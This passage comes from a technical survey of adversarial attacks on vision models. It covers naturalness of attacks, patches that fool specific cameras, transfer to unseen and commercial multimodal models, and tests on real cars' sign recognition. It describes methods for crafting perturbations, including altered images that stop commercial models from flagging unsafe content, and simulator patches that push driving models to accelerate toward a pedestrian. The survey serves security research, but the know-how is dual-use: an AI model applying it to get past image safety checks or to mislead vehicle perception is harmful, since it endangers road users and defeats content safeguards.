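People can also notice an attack by its effect. A worker may see nothing odd about a picture on the table but will notice that the robot has stopped. If the robot starts again whenever someone moves the picture, the cause is easy to find.

### Natural looks and strength

Wei and colleagues describe a trilemma in which physical attacks must trade off effectiveness, stealth and robustness. The table shows how several attacks look and how often they succeed in software. The success rates for road signs are averages over eight classifiers on one dataset, while those for thermal images come from one classifier, so only attacks on the same kind of image can be compared.

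| Attack | Who judged | Naturalness (unaltered images) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wear and tear on signs | 32 people | 3.66 (4.17) | 91.41% |
| Laser beams on signs | 32 people | 2.17 (4.17) | 70.05% |
| Shadows on signs | 32 people | 1.66 (4.17) | 81.40% |
| Curved thermal grid | GPT-5 | 2.33 (3.26) | 94.33% |
| Earlier thermal grid | GPT-5 | 2.21 (3.26) | 19.33% |
| Thermal QR pattern | GPT-5 | 2.15 (3.26) | 22.67% |
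| Thermal blocks | GPT-5 | 2.08 (3.26) | 20.33% |

In both groups, the most natural-looking attack was also the strongest, so a better design can improve appearance and strength at once. The thermal scores are weaker evidence because an AI model gave them, and those attacks differ only slightly in appearance.

The robot patches show the same pattern. When the attacker had full access to the robot's model, the diffusion patches and the best noise-like patches both made every task fail. When the attacker could see only the robot's actions, the diffusion method made 86.0% of tasks fail, compared with 42.3% for a method that adjusted pixels directly with the same number of queries. Han and colleagues attribute the difference to searching among images that the diffusion model can produce, which makes better use of each query.

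Enlarging a single design makes the attack stronger but also easier to notice, however natural the picture looks. The diffusion patches had a modest effect when they covered 1% of the image or less, but caused 77% of tasks to fail at 2% and 99% at 5%.

Irshad and colleagues report a similar trade-off for road signs. As they allowed more damage, the attack's success rate rose and the SSIM between the damaged and clean signs fell. They interpret the falling SSIM as a loss of realism, but a sign with real rust would also differ from a clean one. Asking people to rate signs at several levels of damage would show whether heavier damage looks less believable.

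These comparisons also depend on viewing conditions. In the study of simulated cars, changing only the surroundings and the viewpoint improved an attack's naturalness by up to 34.73%, and cars farther away looked more natural. The UPC attack looked more natural than the AdvCam attack on average, but the order reversed at some angles and at a distance of ten metres, so a comparison from a single viewpoint can rank attacks wrongly.

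Li and colleagues also tracked where participants looked. People rated attacks as less natural when their gaze stayed on the car. The DAS attack was meant to escape human attention, but it did not produce a distinctive gaze pattern. The study did not fully test whether an attack is inconspicuous, because the participants knew they were judging naturalness. A better test would give people another task, such as driving, and ask afterwards whether they had noticed anything.

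### How long the evidence lasts

The longer an altered object stays in place, the more likely someone is to discover the attack. If each passer-by independently has a 0.1% chance of reporting an altered sign, the chance of at least one report is 63% after 1,000 people and 95% after 3,000. Gilmer and colleagues note that a less noticeable attack may go undetected for longer and make it easier for the attacker to deny responsibility. But a disguise such as rust or graffiti can fail even when nobody suspects an attack, because a road crew may replace or clean the sign during routine maintenance.

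| Attack | Person at the scene | Person viewing the recording | What may remain afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint edit to a stored image | Nothing | Often nothing | A saved copy of the image |
| Sticker or imitation damage | The altered object | The altered object | The object and the recording |
| Flickering lamp | Steady light | Stripes | The recording, and the lamp if left behind |
| Infrared laser | No visible light on the sign | A reflection on the sign | The recording |
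| Thermal patch inside clothing | Ordinary clothes | A cold pattern | The recording |

A person may never see an edited file. A car's computer can process a frame and discard it within a fraction of a second, which leaves nothing to inspect. If the system logs its frames, though, the evidence can outlast a sticker. Investigators can enlarge the image, compare it with neighbouring frames and run detection programs that did not exist at the time of the attack.

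How much investigators can learn from the log depends on when the system saves its copy of the image. A copy saved before the edit is clean, so running the same model on it will give a different output from the one in the log, which points to tampering. If the copy is saved after the edit, it reproduces the error, and investigators have to find the perturbation in the pixels. A physical attack also leaves a copy that reproduces the error, but the sticker, stripes or reflection are usually visible to anyone who opens the file.

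## Transfer to unseen cameras and models

An attacker who cannot inspect the target has to design the attack on a surrogate model and rely on transfer. This often works because different models learn to respond to similar features. Suppose the four-pixel model from earlier, with weights 3, −1, 1 and −3, is the surrogate, and the unknown target has weights 2, 1, 1 and −2. The best digital attack on the surrogate, ε(1, −1, 1, −1), raises the target's score by 2ε − ε + ε + 2ε = 4ε, out of a possible 6ε. The attack transfers because the two models' weights have the same sign at three of the four pixels.

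Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, compared the features of real models using centred kernel alignment (CKA). This measure is high when two models treat the same pairs of images as alike:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖).

X and Y contain the two models' features for the same images, with each feature's average subtracted. If one model gives three images the values 1, −1 and 0, and the other gives them 2, −2 and 0, the CKA is 1. If the second model instead gives them 1, 1 and −2, the CKA is 0. Nie and colleagues compared CLIP, a family of open models that link images with text, with two open multimodal models, which take images and text and answer in text. Some layers shortly before the last matched more closely than the last layers did. CKA does not show that attacks will transfer, and computing it requires access to a model's internals, so outsiders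 cannot use it to check commercial models.

A physical attacker faces an unknown camera as well as an unknown model. If the target's camera blurs the image as in the earlier example, ε(1, −1, 1, −1) has no effect, however similar the two models are. An attacker who knew the camera but not the model could use ε(1, 1, −1, −1), which raises the target's score by 4ε with or without the blur.

### A perturbation that fools only one camera

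Phan, Mannan and Heide (2021), in *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines*, isolated the camera's influence by keeping the classifier the same. They looked for a perturbation that makes the classifier output a chosen label behind one ISP but leaves its output unchanged behind others. Their objective has two parts:

minimise L(f(x + δ), t) + Σᵢ λᵢ L(fᵢ(x + δ), fᵢ(x)), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

Here x is the raw image, t is the chosen label, f is the attacked ISP followed by the classifier, and each fᵢ is another ISP followed by the same classifier. The first part falls as f's output approaches t. The second part penalises changes in the classifier's probabilities when the image passes through the other ISPs. Phan and colleagues set every λᵢ to 1 and alternated between steps that reduced each part.

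The four-pixel model shows how much the second part can weaken an attack. The table gives the rise in the model's score for three perturbations with the same l∞ budget.

| Perturbation | Sharp camera | Blurring camera |
|---|---|---|
| ε(1, 1, −1, −1) | 4ε | 4ε |
| ε(1, −1, 1, −1) | 8ε | 0 |
| ε(⅓, 1, −1, −⅓) | 0 | 2.67ε |

The last perturbation has the largest effect on the blurring camera of any that leaves the sharp camera unaffected. Its effect is a third smaller than the 4ε an attacker could reach without that constraint.

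#### Learning a stand-in for the ISP

A commercial ISP is a closed piece of hardware that provides no gradients, so Phan and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate it:

1. Pass raw photographs through the real ISP and record the results.
2. Train the network to reproduce those results.
3. Run PGD on the network and classifier to create perturbed versions of the images to be attacked.
4. Pass the perturbed versions through the real ISP and train the network further on the results.
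5. Run the final attack on the retrained network.

The extra training matters because the first network's pictures looked right but its gradients were often misleading. In one example, an attack fooled the classifier when it received the first network's output but failed on the real ISP. After the extra training, the attack worked on the real ISP too. The attacker need not know how the ISP works but must be able to run images through it, for instance by buying the same chip.

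The team displayed 1,000 photographs on a monitor and captured them with one camera. They added perturbations to the raw data and processed it with four ISPs (two commercial chips and two simple software versions). The table compares attacks that used only the first part of the objective with attacks that used both.

| Attacked ISP | Success, first part only | Errors on other ISPs | Success, both parts | Errors on other ISPs |
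|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movidius Myriad 2 | 93.5% | 28.4–39.7% | 92.2% | 0–4.3% |
| ARM Mali-C71 | 94.4% | 14.5–34.3% | 93.8% | 0–4.8% |
| Demosaicing and smoothing | 97.3% | 18.9–94.3% | 97.3% | 0–4.7% |
| Demosaicing only | 98.2% | 23.3–40.4% | 98.2% | 0–4.8% |

With both parts, the attack still succeeded more than 92% of the time on its target and caused errors on other ISPs less than 5% of the time. Sparing the other cameras barely lowered the success rate here, probably because the attacker can adjust far more values in a raw image than in four pixels. Success on the target required the chosen label, while any wrong label counted as an error on the other ISPs, so the gap would be slightly larger if both were measured the same way.

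Most attackers would be happy to fool every camera, so the results for the first part alone are more relevant to ordinary transfer. In 11 of the 12 pairings, an attack that worked more than 93% of the time on its own ISP caused errors at most 40.4% of the time on the other. The exception was an attack made for the smoothing ISP, which caused errors 94.3% of the time on the ISP without smoothing. The reverse attack caused errors 40.4% of the time. A pattern that survives smoothing presumably also works without it, while a pattern made without smoothing may contain detail that smoothing removes.

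#### Raw data and displayed pictures

Phan and colleagues changed the data after the sensor had recorded it, so this is a digital attack when classified by where the attacker acts, although they call it a "physical ISP attack". A real attacker would need access to the link between the sensor and the ISP.

Phan and colleagues tested lenses physically by altering the picture on a monitor, so that its light passed through a lens, the sensor and the ISP. The two cameras differed only in their lenses, one commercial and the other a simpler design that the team had manufactured. Attacks succeeded 90.7% and 91.5% of the time on the intended lens and caused errors 4.5% and 5.2% of the time on the other. The perturbations had distinctive patterns of fine and coarse detail, which the team attributes to differences in how well each lens transmits detail of a given size. The camera stood on a tripod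 facing the screen, so the test does not show whether such patterns would survive a change of distance or angle.

The pipeline can also strengthen an attack. Phan and colleagues attacked a classifier designed to resist small perturbations and succeeded up to 58.2% of the time, compared with 26.6% in tests by the classifier's designers. The change on the monitor stayed within 16/255, but the optics and ISP amplified it beyond that limit before it reached the classifier. A classifier that resists small changes at its input may therefore still fail when an equally small change is made in the scene.

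### The six-camera study

The lens and ISP attacks require the attacker to know which camera to imitate. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patches for Designing Camera-Agnostic Attacks against Person Detection*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2024) assumed that the attacker does not know this, and aimed to make one printed patch that would hide a person from the detector YOLOv5 on any camera.

They trained a network to imitate an ISP with six adjustable settings for colour, tone and denoising. Two optimisations then took turns. The "attacker" adjusted the patch P to increase the detector's loss, and the "defender" adjusted the settings Θ to reduce it:

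max over P, min over Θ: L(g(I, ISP(P; Θ)), y).

Here g is the detector, I is a photograph and y is the correct output. The patch therefore has to work under the settings that weaken it most, as in the earlier min-max experiment with six versions of an image. The simulated ISP processes only the patch, which the software then pastes into an ordinary photograph, whereas a real camera would process the patch and its surroundings together.

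In the physical test, a person carried each printed patch in front of two conventional cameras and four phones. The table shows the percentage of pictures in which the detector missed the person. AdvPatch and T-SEA are earlier attacks.

| Patch | Sony | Canon | iPhone | Redmi | Huawei | Samsung | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AdvPatch | 20 | 35 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 17.5 |
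| T-SEA | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| New method, no camera model | 55 | 70 | 60 | 75 | 85 | 75 | 70.0 |
| New method, random camera settings | 75 | 65 | 70 | 70 | 80 | 50 | 68.3 |
| New method, full | 95 | 95 | 100 | 90 | 100 | 95 | 95.8 |

Each camera took only 20 pictures of each patch, five in each of four sessions. A score of 95% therefore means 19 successes, and 90% and 100% differ by only two pictures. Even if the pictures were independent, the true rate behind a 95% score could be as low as about 75%. AdvPatch's successes ranged from none on the iPhone to seven on the Canon, which is harder to explain by chance, although pictures from the same session are probably similar and so not independent.

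#### What the camera model adds

On average, the full method beat AdvPatch by 78 percentage points. Without any camera model, it still beat AdvPatch by 52.5 points, so about two-thirds of the gain came from something other than the camera model. AdvPatch was also weak when pasted digitally into photographs, where it hid only 19.7% of people from this detector, close to its average of 17.5% in the physical test.

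Adding the camera model with random settings did not help. The remaining 26 points appeared only when the optimisation searched for the worst settings. This is some evidence that preparing for the hardest camera works better than preparing for an average one, but each row represents a single patch, and another run might have produced a better or worse one.

The advantage looks less secure in Wei and colleagues' test of defences, where applying JPEG compression before detection removed most of it. The attack success rate rose from 70.0% to 90.8% for the patch made without a camera model and from 68.3% to 89.2% for the one made with random settings, while the rate for the full method's patch fell slightly, from 95.8% to 93.3%.

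The group also argues that ISPs naturally weaken attacks, but its own digital results mostly contradict this. It tested nine patches, including random noise, under four simulated ISP settings. In 35 of the 36 cases, the patch hid more people with the simulated ISP than without it. The settings may simply have made partly covered people harder to detect.

#### Why T-SEA failed when printed

T-SEA hid 44.5% of people digitally but succeeded in at most 5% of pictures on any camera. The cameras may contribute little to this drop, because T-SEA's success rate rose slightly, to between 44.7% and 53.0%, under all four ISP settings tested in software.

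Wei and colleagues attribute the apparent loss to T-SEA's tendency to make the detector draw several boxes on one person. In the physical test, they counted an attack as a failure even if a box covered only half of the body. The digital test counted correct detections, and a box that covers half of a person can be too inaccurate to count as one. Some of the loss may therefore come from the change in scoring. Rescoring the digital images by the physical rule would show how much.

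### Designing for an unknown model

An attacker who can query the target does not need transfer. In a comparison by Ai and colleagues, a method that used only the target's text answers succeeded 81% of the time with about 150 queries, compared with 91% for PGD with full access. Physical attackers usually have to prepare on surrogates because they can't see the outputs of a target such as a passing car.

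Attacking an ensemble of surrogates can improve transfer. A simple average of the scores can hide a failure on one surrogate, so Nie and colleagues subtract a penalty for variance among the scores. Suppose one perturbation scores 0.9 on the first surrogate and 0.1 on the second, and another scores 0.45 on both. The first has the higher average (0.50 against 0.45), but its variance is 0.16. With a penalty weight of 1, its score falls to 0.34, while the second stays at 0.45 because its variance is zero.

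Attackers can also crop, resize or recolour the image at each step and average the gradients. The calculation is the same as in EOT, but the aim here is to keep the pattern from depending on the quirks of one surrogate. Nie and colleagues also vary the surrogates by randomly switching off some of the models' internal values.

Multimodal models write free text, so there is no fixed list of labels to attack. Feature-level objectives use the surrogate models' internal features in place of a label. The attacker picks a target picture, such as a market scene, and changes the source image until the surrogates' features for the two are similar. Nie and colleagues match features over several late layers, guided by their CKA results.

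In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) compare small regions of two images as well as the whole images. They group each image's regional features into ten clusters, then match the clusters using optimal transport, which finds the pairing with the smallest total mismatch. Clusters without a good match get less influence, because forcing a match could exploit a coincidence in one surrogate model.

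The table shows how some of these choices affect average success against six commercial models. The two groups of rows come from different tests, so only rows in the same group are comparable.

| Change to the attack | Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three surrogates instead of one | Nie | 60.0% | 81.4% |
| Ten crops per step instead of three | Nie | 71.7% | 81.4% |
| Randomly switching off internal values | Nie | 71.2% | 81.4% |
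| Matching regions as well as whole images | Jia | 69.2% | 85.5% |
| Varying brightness and colour | Jia | 67.5% | 85.5% |

A fourth surrogate raised Nie and colleagues' figure only to 82.2%. All four were versions of CLIP, so the fourth may have added little that was new.

### Uploaded images and commercial models

In August 2026, Jia and colleagues tested their attack digitally on five recent commercial models, using 1,000 pairs of source and target images and a perturbation budget of 16/255. The attacker had no access to the commercial models and prepared the images on five open surrogate models. The table compares the results with MPCAttack, the strongest earlier method on average.

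| Model | MPCAttack | Jia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 25.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31.5% | 61.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.9% | 59.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 71.3% | 81.2% |

Nie and colleagues report an average of 77.1% on ten commercial models, also with a digital attack and the same budget. On GPT-5.4, which both groups tested, Nie and colleagues report 77.2% and Jia and colleagues report 67.2%. But the two strongest earlier methods that both groups ran, MPCAttack and M-Attack-V2, also scored higher in Nie and colleagues' test, by about 4.5 and 8 points. Much of the 10-point gap may therefore come from the test, so it does not show that Nie and colleagues' attack is better.

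Newer models are not consistently harder to fool. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports attack success rates of 69.2% on Claude 4.6 and 76.5% on Claude 4.7. In Jia and colleagues' tests, the rate fell from 82.2% on Claude Opus 4.8 to 75.6% on Opus 5, but rose from 77.6% on Gemini 3.5 Flash to 81.2% on Gemini 3.7 Flash.

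#### What counts as success

These rates depend on a lenient definition of success. The target model describes both the altered image and the attacker's target picture, and another AI model rates the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. A score of about 0.5 counts as success. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) also reports that, at a threshold of 0.9, a similar attack succeeded on commercial models only 3.3% to 15.0% of the time. The attacks usually make a model describe something related to the target picture, and much less often something that closely matches it.

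An attack can do harm even when the model's description only loosely matches the attacker's target. To get an unsafe image past a model, for example, any harmless description will do. Nie and colleagues altered unsafe images and asked commercial models whether they were unsafe. GPT-5.5 flagged 76.3% of the originals but only 9.1% of the altered versions, and Claude Opus 4.8 went from 65.7% to 1.0%. More reasoning did not reliably protect the models. In the ordinary description test, the attack's success rate on GPT-5.5 rose from 64% without reasoning to 70% with high reasoning effort.

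#### Smaller budgets and further processing

A smaller perturbation budget makes these attacks harder to notice but also weaker. When Nie and colleagues halved theirs to 8/255, the average success rate on six commercial models fell from 81.4% to 47.7%.

Processing the image after the edit weakens these attacks but does not stop them. In a test with 100 pairs of images, the success rate of Jia and colleagues' attack fell from 85.5% to 80.3% after JPEG compression and to 60.5% after a filter that replaced each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood. Photographing a printed copy would alter the image much more. Neither group printed its images, so high transfer from an uploaded file is weak evidence of how well the same pattern would work on a poster.

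Most of these attacks also compute a new perturbation for each image. *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (2026) instead looks for a single perturbation that steers commercial models towards the target on many images. This is closer to a physical attack with a printed sticker, which can't be changed for each photograph.

### Driving models in a simulator

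*Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2025) tested how well adversarial patches transfer between three models that look at a road scene and recommend an action in words. The group designed the patches for printing but tested them only in CARLA, a driving simulator. In one scenario, a patch on a bus shelter was meant to make the model recommend accelerating towards a pedestrian. The table gives the percentage of frames in which the model recommended the unsafe action.

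| Patch made for | Dolphins | OmniDrive | LeapVAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 76.0 | 58.3 | 62.1 |
| OmniDrive | 61.7 | 84.4 | 68.5 |
| LeapVAD | 65.2 | 72.1 | 71.7 |

Every patch worked on every model more than half of the time. Fernandez and colleagues summarise this with a transfer rate, which is a patch's success rate on another model divided by its success rate on the model it was made for. They report transfer rates of 0.73 to 0.91 for this scenario.

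One of these rates does not follow the definition. The LeapVAD patch succeeded in 72.1% of frames on OmniDrive and 71.7% on LeapVAD, so the rate should be 1.01. The paper reports 0.85 because it divides by 84.4%, the success rate of OmniDrive's own patch. Correcting this raises the average rate at the crosswalk from 0.815 to 0.84. The same error occurs in a highway scenario.

The correction also makes OmniDrive look the most exposed, with an average incoming rate of 0.89, compared with 0.82 for Dolphins and 0.81 for LeapVAD. Fernandez and colleagues conclude instead that OmniDrive's different image encoder, the part that turns a picture into features, partly protects it. Each cell in the table comes from five runs with about 8 to 12 frames each, so the real differences between the models may be small.

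The group attributes 77% to 82% of the models' vulnerability to their image encoders rather than to the parts that process language. This fits the idea that attacks transfer through shared visual features. But all three models received pictures from the same simulated camera, so the experiment did not test transfer to an unseen camera, which a physical attacker would also face.

### Patches across object detectors

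Zhu and colleagues optimised their autonomous-driving patch on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN and tested it on a third detector, SSD. They also trained patches on other combinations, so each detector was left out of training once. The table gives the detectors' mean average precision when the patch was pasted into photographs, where lower scores mean a stronger attack.

| Detector | Plain grey patch | Detector left out of training | All three used in training |
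|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 58.89 | 28.15 | 22.91 |
| SSD | 56.89 | 32.08 | 30.65 |
| Faster R-CNN | 46.95 | 33.87 | 29.40 |

Most of the attack's effect transferred to unseen detectors. With the grey patch as the baseline, the attack kept 85% of its effect on YOLOv5, 95% on SSD and 75% on Faster R-CNN when the detector was unseen. The patches also transferred between datasets, since the group trained them on one collection of photographs and tested them on another.

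Zhu and colleagues also printed their patch and show photographs in which detectors miss cars and people. They give no success rates for these tests, so all the figures for transfer between detectors come from digital tests.

The physical attacks described earlier had mixed results on unseen models. The stop-sign poster made for YOLO v2 also fooled Faster R-CNN, though much less often outdoors, and the phone-screen patches defeated a commercial face-recognition camera about half the time. Adversarial T-shirts made for older detectors rarely hid their wearers from newer models.

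### Whether varied views help with unseen models

The kind of variation used in EOT can also improve transfer between models. The clearest evidence is a comparison by Jia and colleagues. They varied brightness and colour to imitate differences in exposure and white balance, which raised success on commercial models from 67.5% to 85.5%.

Almost any variation that makes a perturbation less dependent on one surrogate's quirks may help, and realistic variation may add only a little more. Admix blends other pictures into the image during optimisation, which no camera does, yet it reached 81.8% in the same test and provided about four-fifths of the method's gain.

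Variation does not always improve transfer, however. In the six-camera study, random ISP settings did not improve results across cameras. When Zhu and colleagues stopped blanking out random parts of their patch during training, the score on the unseen SSD detector rose only from 32.08 to 33.10. None of these experiments varied the viewing conditions during training and then measured how well a printed pattern worked on an unseen model. A physical attacker who uses EOT may also get some transfer between models, but the evidence for this comes from digital tests.

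### Transfer with equal knowledge of the target

Physical attacks can appear to transfer badly when researchers compare a digital attack on a known model with a printed attack on an unknown one. A fairer measure is the share of an attack's effect that remains when only the target changes. The table gives that share for the experiments where it can be calculated, including the corrected driving results.

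| Attack | How it was tested | What changed | Effect kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues' patches | Pasted into photographs | Detector | 75–95% |
| Fernandez and colleagues' patches | Driving simulator | Driving model | 73–101% |
| Stop-sign poster, indoors | Printed and filmed | Detector | 100% |
| Stop-sign poster, outdoors | Printed and filmed | Detector | 55% |
| Phan and colleagues' perturbations, first part only | Added to raw data | ISP | 15–97% |

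When the model changed, the poster lost none of its effect indoors and nearly half of it outdoors, while the loss for the digital patches fell between the two. These figures do not show a general penalty for physical attacks. The comparison is weak evidence for or against such a penalty, because the experiments used different models and measures of success, and both printed results come from a single poster.

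Some physical attacks may also transfer well. Lu and colleagues suspected that conspicuous patterns work because they contain shapes the network recognises. If so, different models are more likely to respond similarly to those shapes than to a faint texture fitted to one network.

Changing the camera can also sharply reduce an attack's success even when the model stays the same, as the ISP results show. However, those perturbations were faint, and the patch made with the full method in the six-camera study worked on every camera tested. The physical attacker's main disadvantage may therefore be facing an unknown camera as well as an unknown model, rather than weaker transfer between models.

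Separating the two kinds of transfer would take little new work. Researchers could photograph a printed patch with several cameras, then run the photographs through the detector used to design the patch and through others it was not optimised for. For comparison, they could paste the patch digitally into matching photographs. Wei and colleagues already have 720 photographs from six cameras but report results for only one detector.

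## From one misread frame to a deployed system's error

Most success rates for adversarial examples are measured on single images. A car's camera records 20 or 30 images a second, and the car's driving decisions depend on many of them. A tracker links detections of the same object across frames, a planner determines what the car should do, and a controller turns that decision into steering and braking.

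A tracker can cancel out isolated errors. It typically starts following an object after H detections in a row and drops it after R misses in a row. In Baidu Apollo, a widely used driving platform, H is 4 and R is 6. Once the tracker is following a stop sign, it keeps the sign through five missed frames if the detector finds it in the sixth. Some researchers set R to 40, so at 20 frames a second an attack would have to hide the sign for two seconds without a break.

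An attacker with access to the data path after capture can alter every frame and compute a new perturbation for each. *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (2023) describes an attacker who installs a malicious update in OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system, and changes live camera frames before they reach the cruise-control model. A printed pattern does not change as the car approaches, so it has to work at every distance and angle at which the car can still react.

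### Four commercial cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested printed attacks on four 2023 or 2024 vehicle models, all from the 15 best-selling brands in the United States. They tried to stop the cars from displaying a stop sign or a 25 mph speed limit sign. The attacker knew nothing about the cars' software and optimised the stickers on a surrogate model, either YOLOv5 or Faster R-CNN.

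The team used three published methods: RP₂, the stop-sign sticker method from Eykholt's group, and two later methods, SIB and FTE. Two of the cars recognise stop signs and three recognise speed limits, which makes five pairs of car and sign. With three methods and two surrogates, there were 30 combinations. The team drove past each sign three times at 5 mph, starting about 50 metres away, and the cars recognised every unaltered sign.

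| Method | Success on unknown models in the original paper | Combinations that fooled a car |
|---|---|---|
| RP₂ | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| All three | 51.6% on average | 2 of 30 (6.67%) |

The two successful combinations worked in all three runs. Both hid the stop sign from the same car, which still recognised the speed limit sign under every attack. FTE failed in every test, although its original paper reports that it fooled a commercial car.

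Three runs are too few to rule out an attack that works occasionally. Even an attack that succeeded half the time would fail all three runs one time in eight. The two averages also measure different things. The original papers mostly averaged success over individual frames, while Wang, Xie and colleagues counted a run as a success only if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

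### Signs that a car remembers

To find out why the attacks did so poorly, the group parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute, and then drove past where it had been. Three of the four cars behaved as if the sign were still there. An ordinary tracker would have dropped it within about three seconds. The group infers that these cars store a sign's type and location until they have passed it, a design the group calls spatial memorisation.

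Suppose a car has n separate moments at which it could detect and store a sign, and an attack succeeds at each one with probability p. To hide a real sign, the attack has to succeed every time, because one correct detection puts the sign in memory. If the moments are independent, the probabilities multiply:

chance of hiding a real sign = pⁿ.

To make a false sign appear, the attack has to succeed only once. It fails at all n moments with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so:

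chance of making a false sign appear = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Success at each moment (p) | Hiding, n = 5 | Hiding, n = 20 | Appearing, n = 5 | Appearing, n = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | 41% | 88% |
| 0.5 | 3% | Under 0.1% | 97% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.9 | 59% | 12% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

An attack with a 90% chance of working at each moment has only about a 12% chance of hiding a sign at all 20 moments, while one with a 10% chance at each moment has about an 88% chance of making a false sign appear at least once. For an even chance of success over the 20 moments, a hiding attack would need to work about 96.6% of the time at each moment, and an appearing attack only about 3.4%.

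The number of moments depends on speed. Wang, Xie and colleagues set it to d/(vt), where d is the distance at which the system can first detect the sign, v is the car's speed and t is the time the system needs to store a detection. A 50-metre approach takes about 22 seconds at 5 mph and about 3 seconds at 35 mph. If storing a detection takes one second, an attack with a p of 0.9 would hide the sign about 10% of the time at the lower speed and 73% at the higher one. The slow test drives may therefore have made the hiding attacks look weaker than they would be on a road.

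#### Correlated frames

Neighbouring frames show the same print in almost the same light from almost the same distance, so an attack tends to succeed or fail in several of them together. If all 20 moments always had the same outcome, the chance of hiding a sign at a p of 0.9 would be 90%, and the chance of making one appear at a p of 0.1 would be 10%. If the moments instead formed four independent groups of five, with one outcome per group, the figures would be 66% and 34%. This correlation makes hiding attacks more likely to succeed and appearing attacks less likely to. At the same p, hiding a sign still can't be easier than making one appear, because an attack that succeeds at every moment has also succeeded at one.

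Success also varies with distance, which an average doesn't show. Wang, Xie and colleagues tested the RP₂ attack outdoors with printed stop signs, against a detector the attacker knew fully. The attack hid the sign in 56.8% of frames on average, but in only 10.0% of those taken from 5 to 10 metres away. Allowing for the car's memory of earlier frames, they estimate that RP₂ would hide the sign from a car 6.6% of the time. For another attack, SIB, they estimate 45.1% for hiding a stop sign and 87.6% for making one appear. The calculation treats success at each moment as independent, so it probably underestimates hiding and overestimates appearing.

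Memory cannot explain all the failures. One of the four cars showed no evidence of it, yet all six attacks on that car failed. Two attacks fooled another car even though it kept stop signs in memory. Some of the stickers may not have transferred from the surrogate model to the cars' models.

#### False signs on the dashboard

Tests of appearing attacks on commercial cars fit the calculation better. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, used an image generator to design pictures that a car would mistake for a road sign. They had no access to the software of the two cars they tested. They drove past the pictures ten times in each scenario, and the car displayed a false 5 km/h limit or "Children Crossing" sign in 97% of runs. Only 21% of people who viewed the pictures thought they contained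 the real sign. The attack differs from the hiding attacks in design as well as aim, so memory may not explain the whole gap between 97% and 6.67%.

A false sign can also appear too late to affect the driving. Ma and colleagues ran a closed-loop simulation, in which each action by the car changes what its camera records next. The car stopped for their false stop sign in all ten runs and for earlier designs in none. Their sign worked from 30 metres, while one of the earlier designs worked only within about 15 metres, which left the car too little time to respond. A single late detection may change a dashboard display without making a car brake.

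### The car that misread speed limits in 2019

Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, had much more success with a single production car, also without access to its recognition model. About 40% of their printed speed limit signs fooled the car, and those signs worked on almost every lap of a test track, at 30 to 70 km/h.

However, they had preselected the signs. They displayed about 1,500 designs on a television, photographed the screen from various distances and angles, and tested the photographs on a classifier that had not been used to create the designs. About 100 designs fooled it in more than 90% of the usable positions, and the group chose the signs to print from these. An attacker could do the same and would need only one sign that worked. But 40% of preselected signs is not comparable with 6.67% of unscreened combinations.

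The two groups also counted success differently. Morgulis and colleagues wanted the car to read one speed limit as another, so they counted no reaction as a failure, whereas Wang, Xie and colleagues wanted no reaction. The 40% also includes signs that made the recognition system freeze for about a minute, which the group had not expected.

Memory could help or hinder this kind of attack, depending on how the car updates its reading of a sign, which neither group tested. The attack has to work from far away if the car keeps its first reading, but close up if a later reading replaces it.

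A weakness in one version of a product may be gone in the next. The security company McAfee used tape on a road sign to mislead two 2016 Tesla models that had Mobileye cameras. Fortune (2020) reported that tests on Mobileye's latest system did not reveal the same vulnerability.

### High misdetection without a missed stop

Two years before the commercial tests appeared at a conference, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), from the same research group, asked in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* whether hiding a stop sign from a detector would make a car drive through it. They filmed printed signs along a road, measured how often each detector found them at each distance, and had a driving simulator discard detections to match those rates. The simulated car had a tracker, a planner and a controller. The stickers came from the same three methods, and in most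 cases the attacker had full knowledge of the detector.

The most effective attack, RP₂ against YOLOv2, made the detector miss the sign 71.2% of the time on average. Yet no attack made the car cross the stop line in any run at 25, 30 or 35 mph, which the detection rates for RP₂ help explain.

| Distance | Unaltered sign detected | Sign with stickers detected |
|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 100% | 58.2% |
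| 5–10 m | 100% | 90.0% |
| 10–15 m | 71.3% | 76.2% |
| 15–20 m | 31.3% | 34.6% |
| 20–25 m | 0% | 0.1% |
| 25–45 m | 0% | 0% |

The 71.2% is an average over nine distance ranges. In the five farthest, the detector could not find the unaltered sign either. Over the four nearest, it missed the sign with stickers 35% of the time and the unaltered one 24% of the time. Between 10 and 20 metres, the stickers did not make the detector miss the sign more often.

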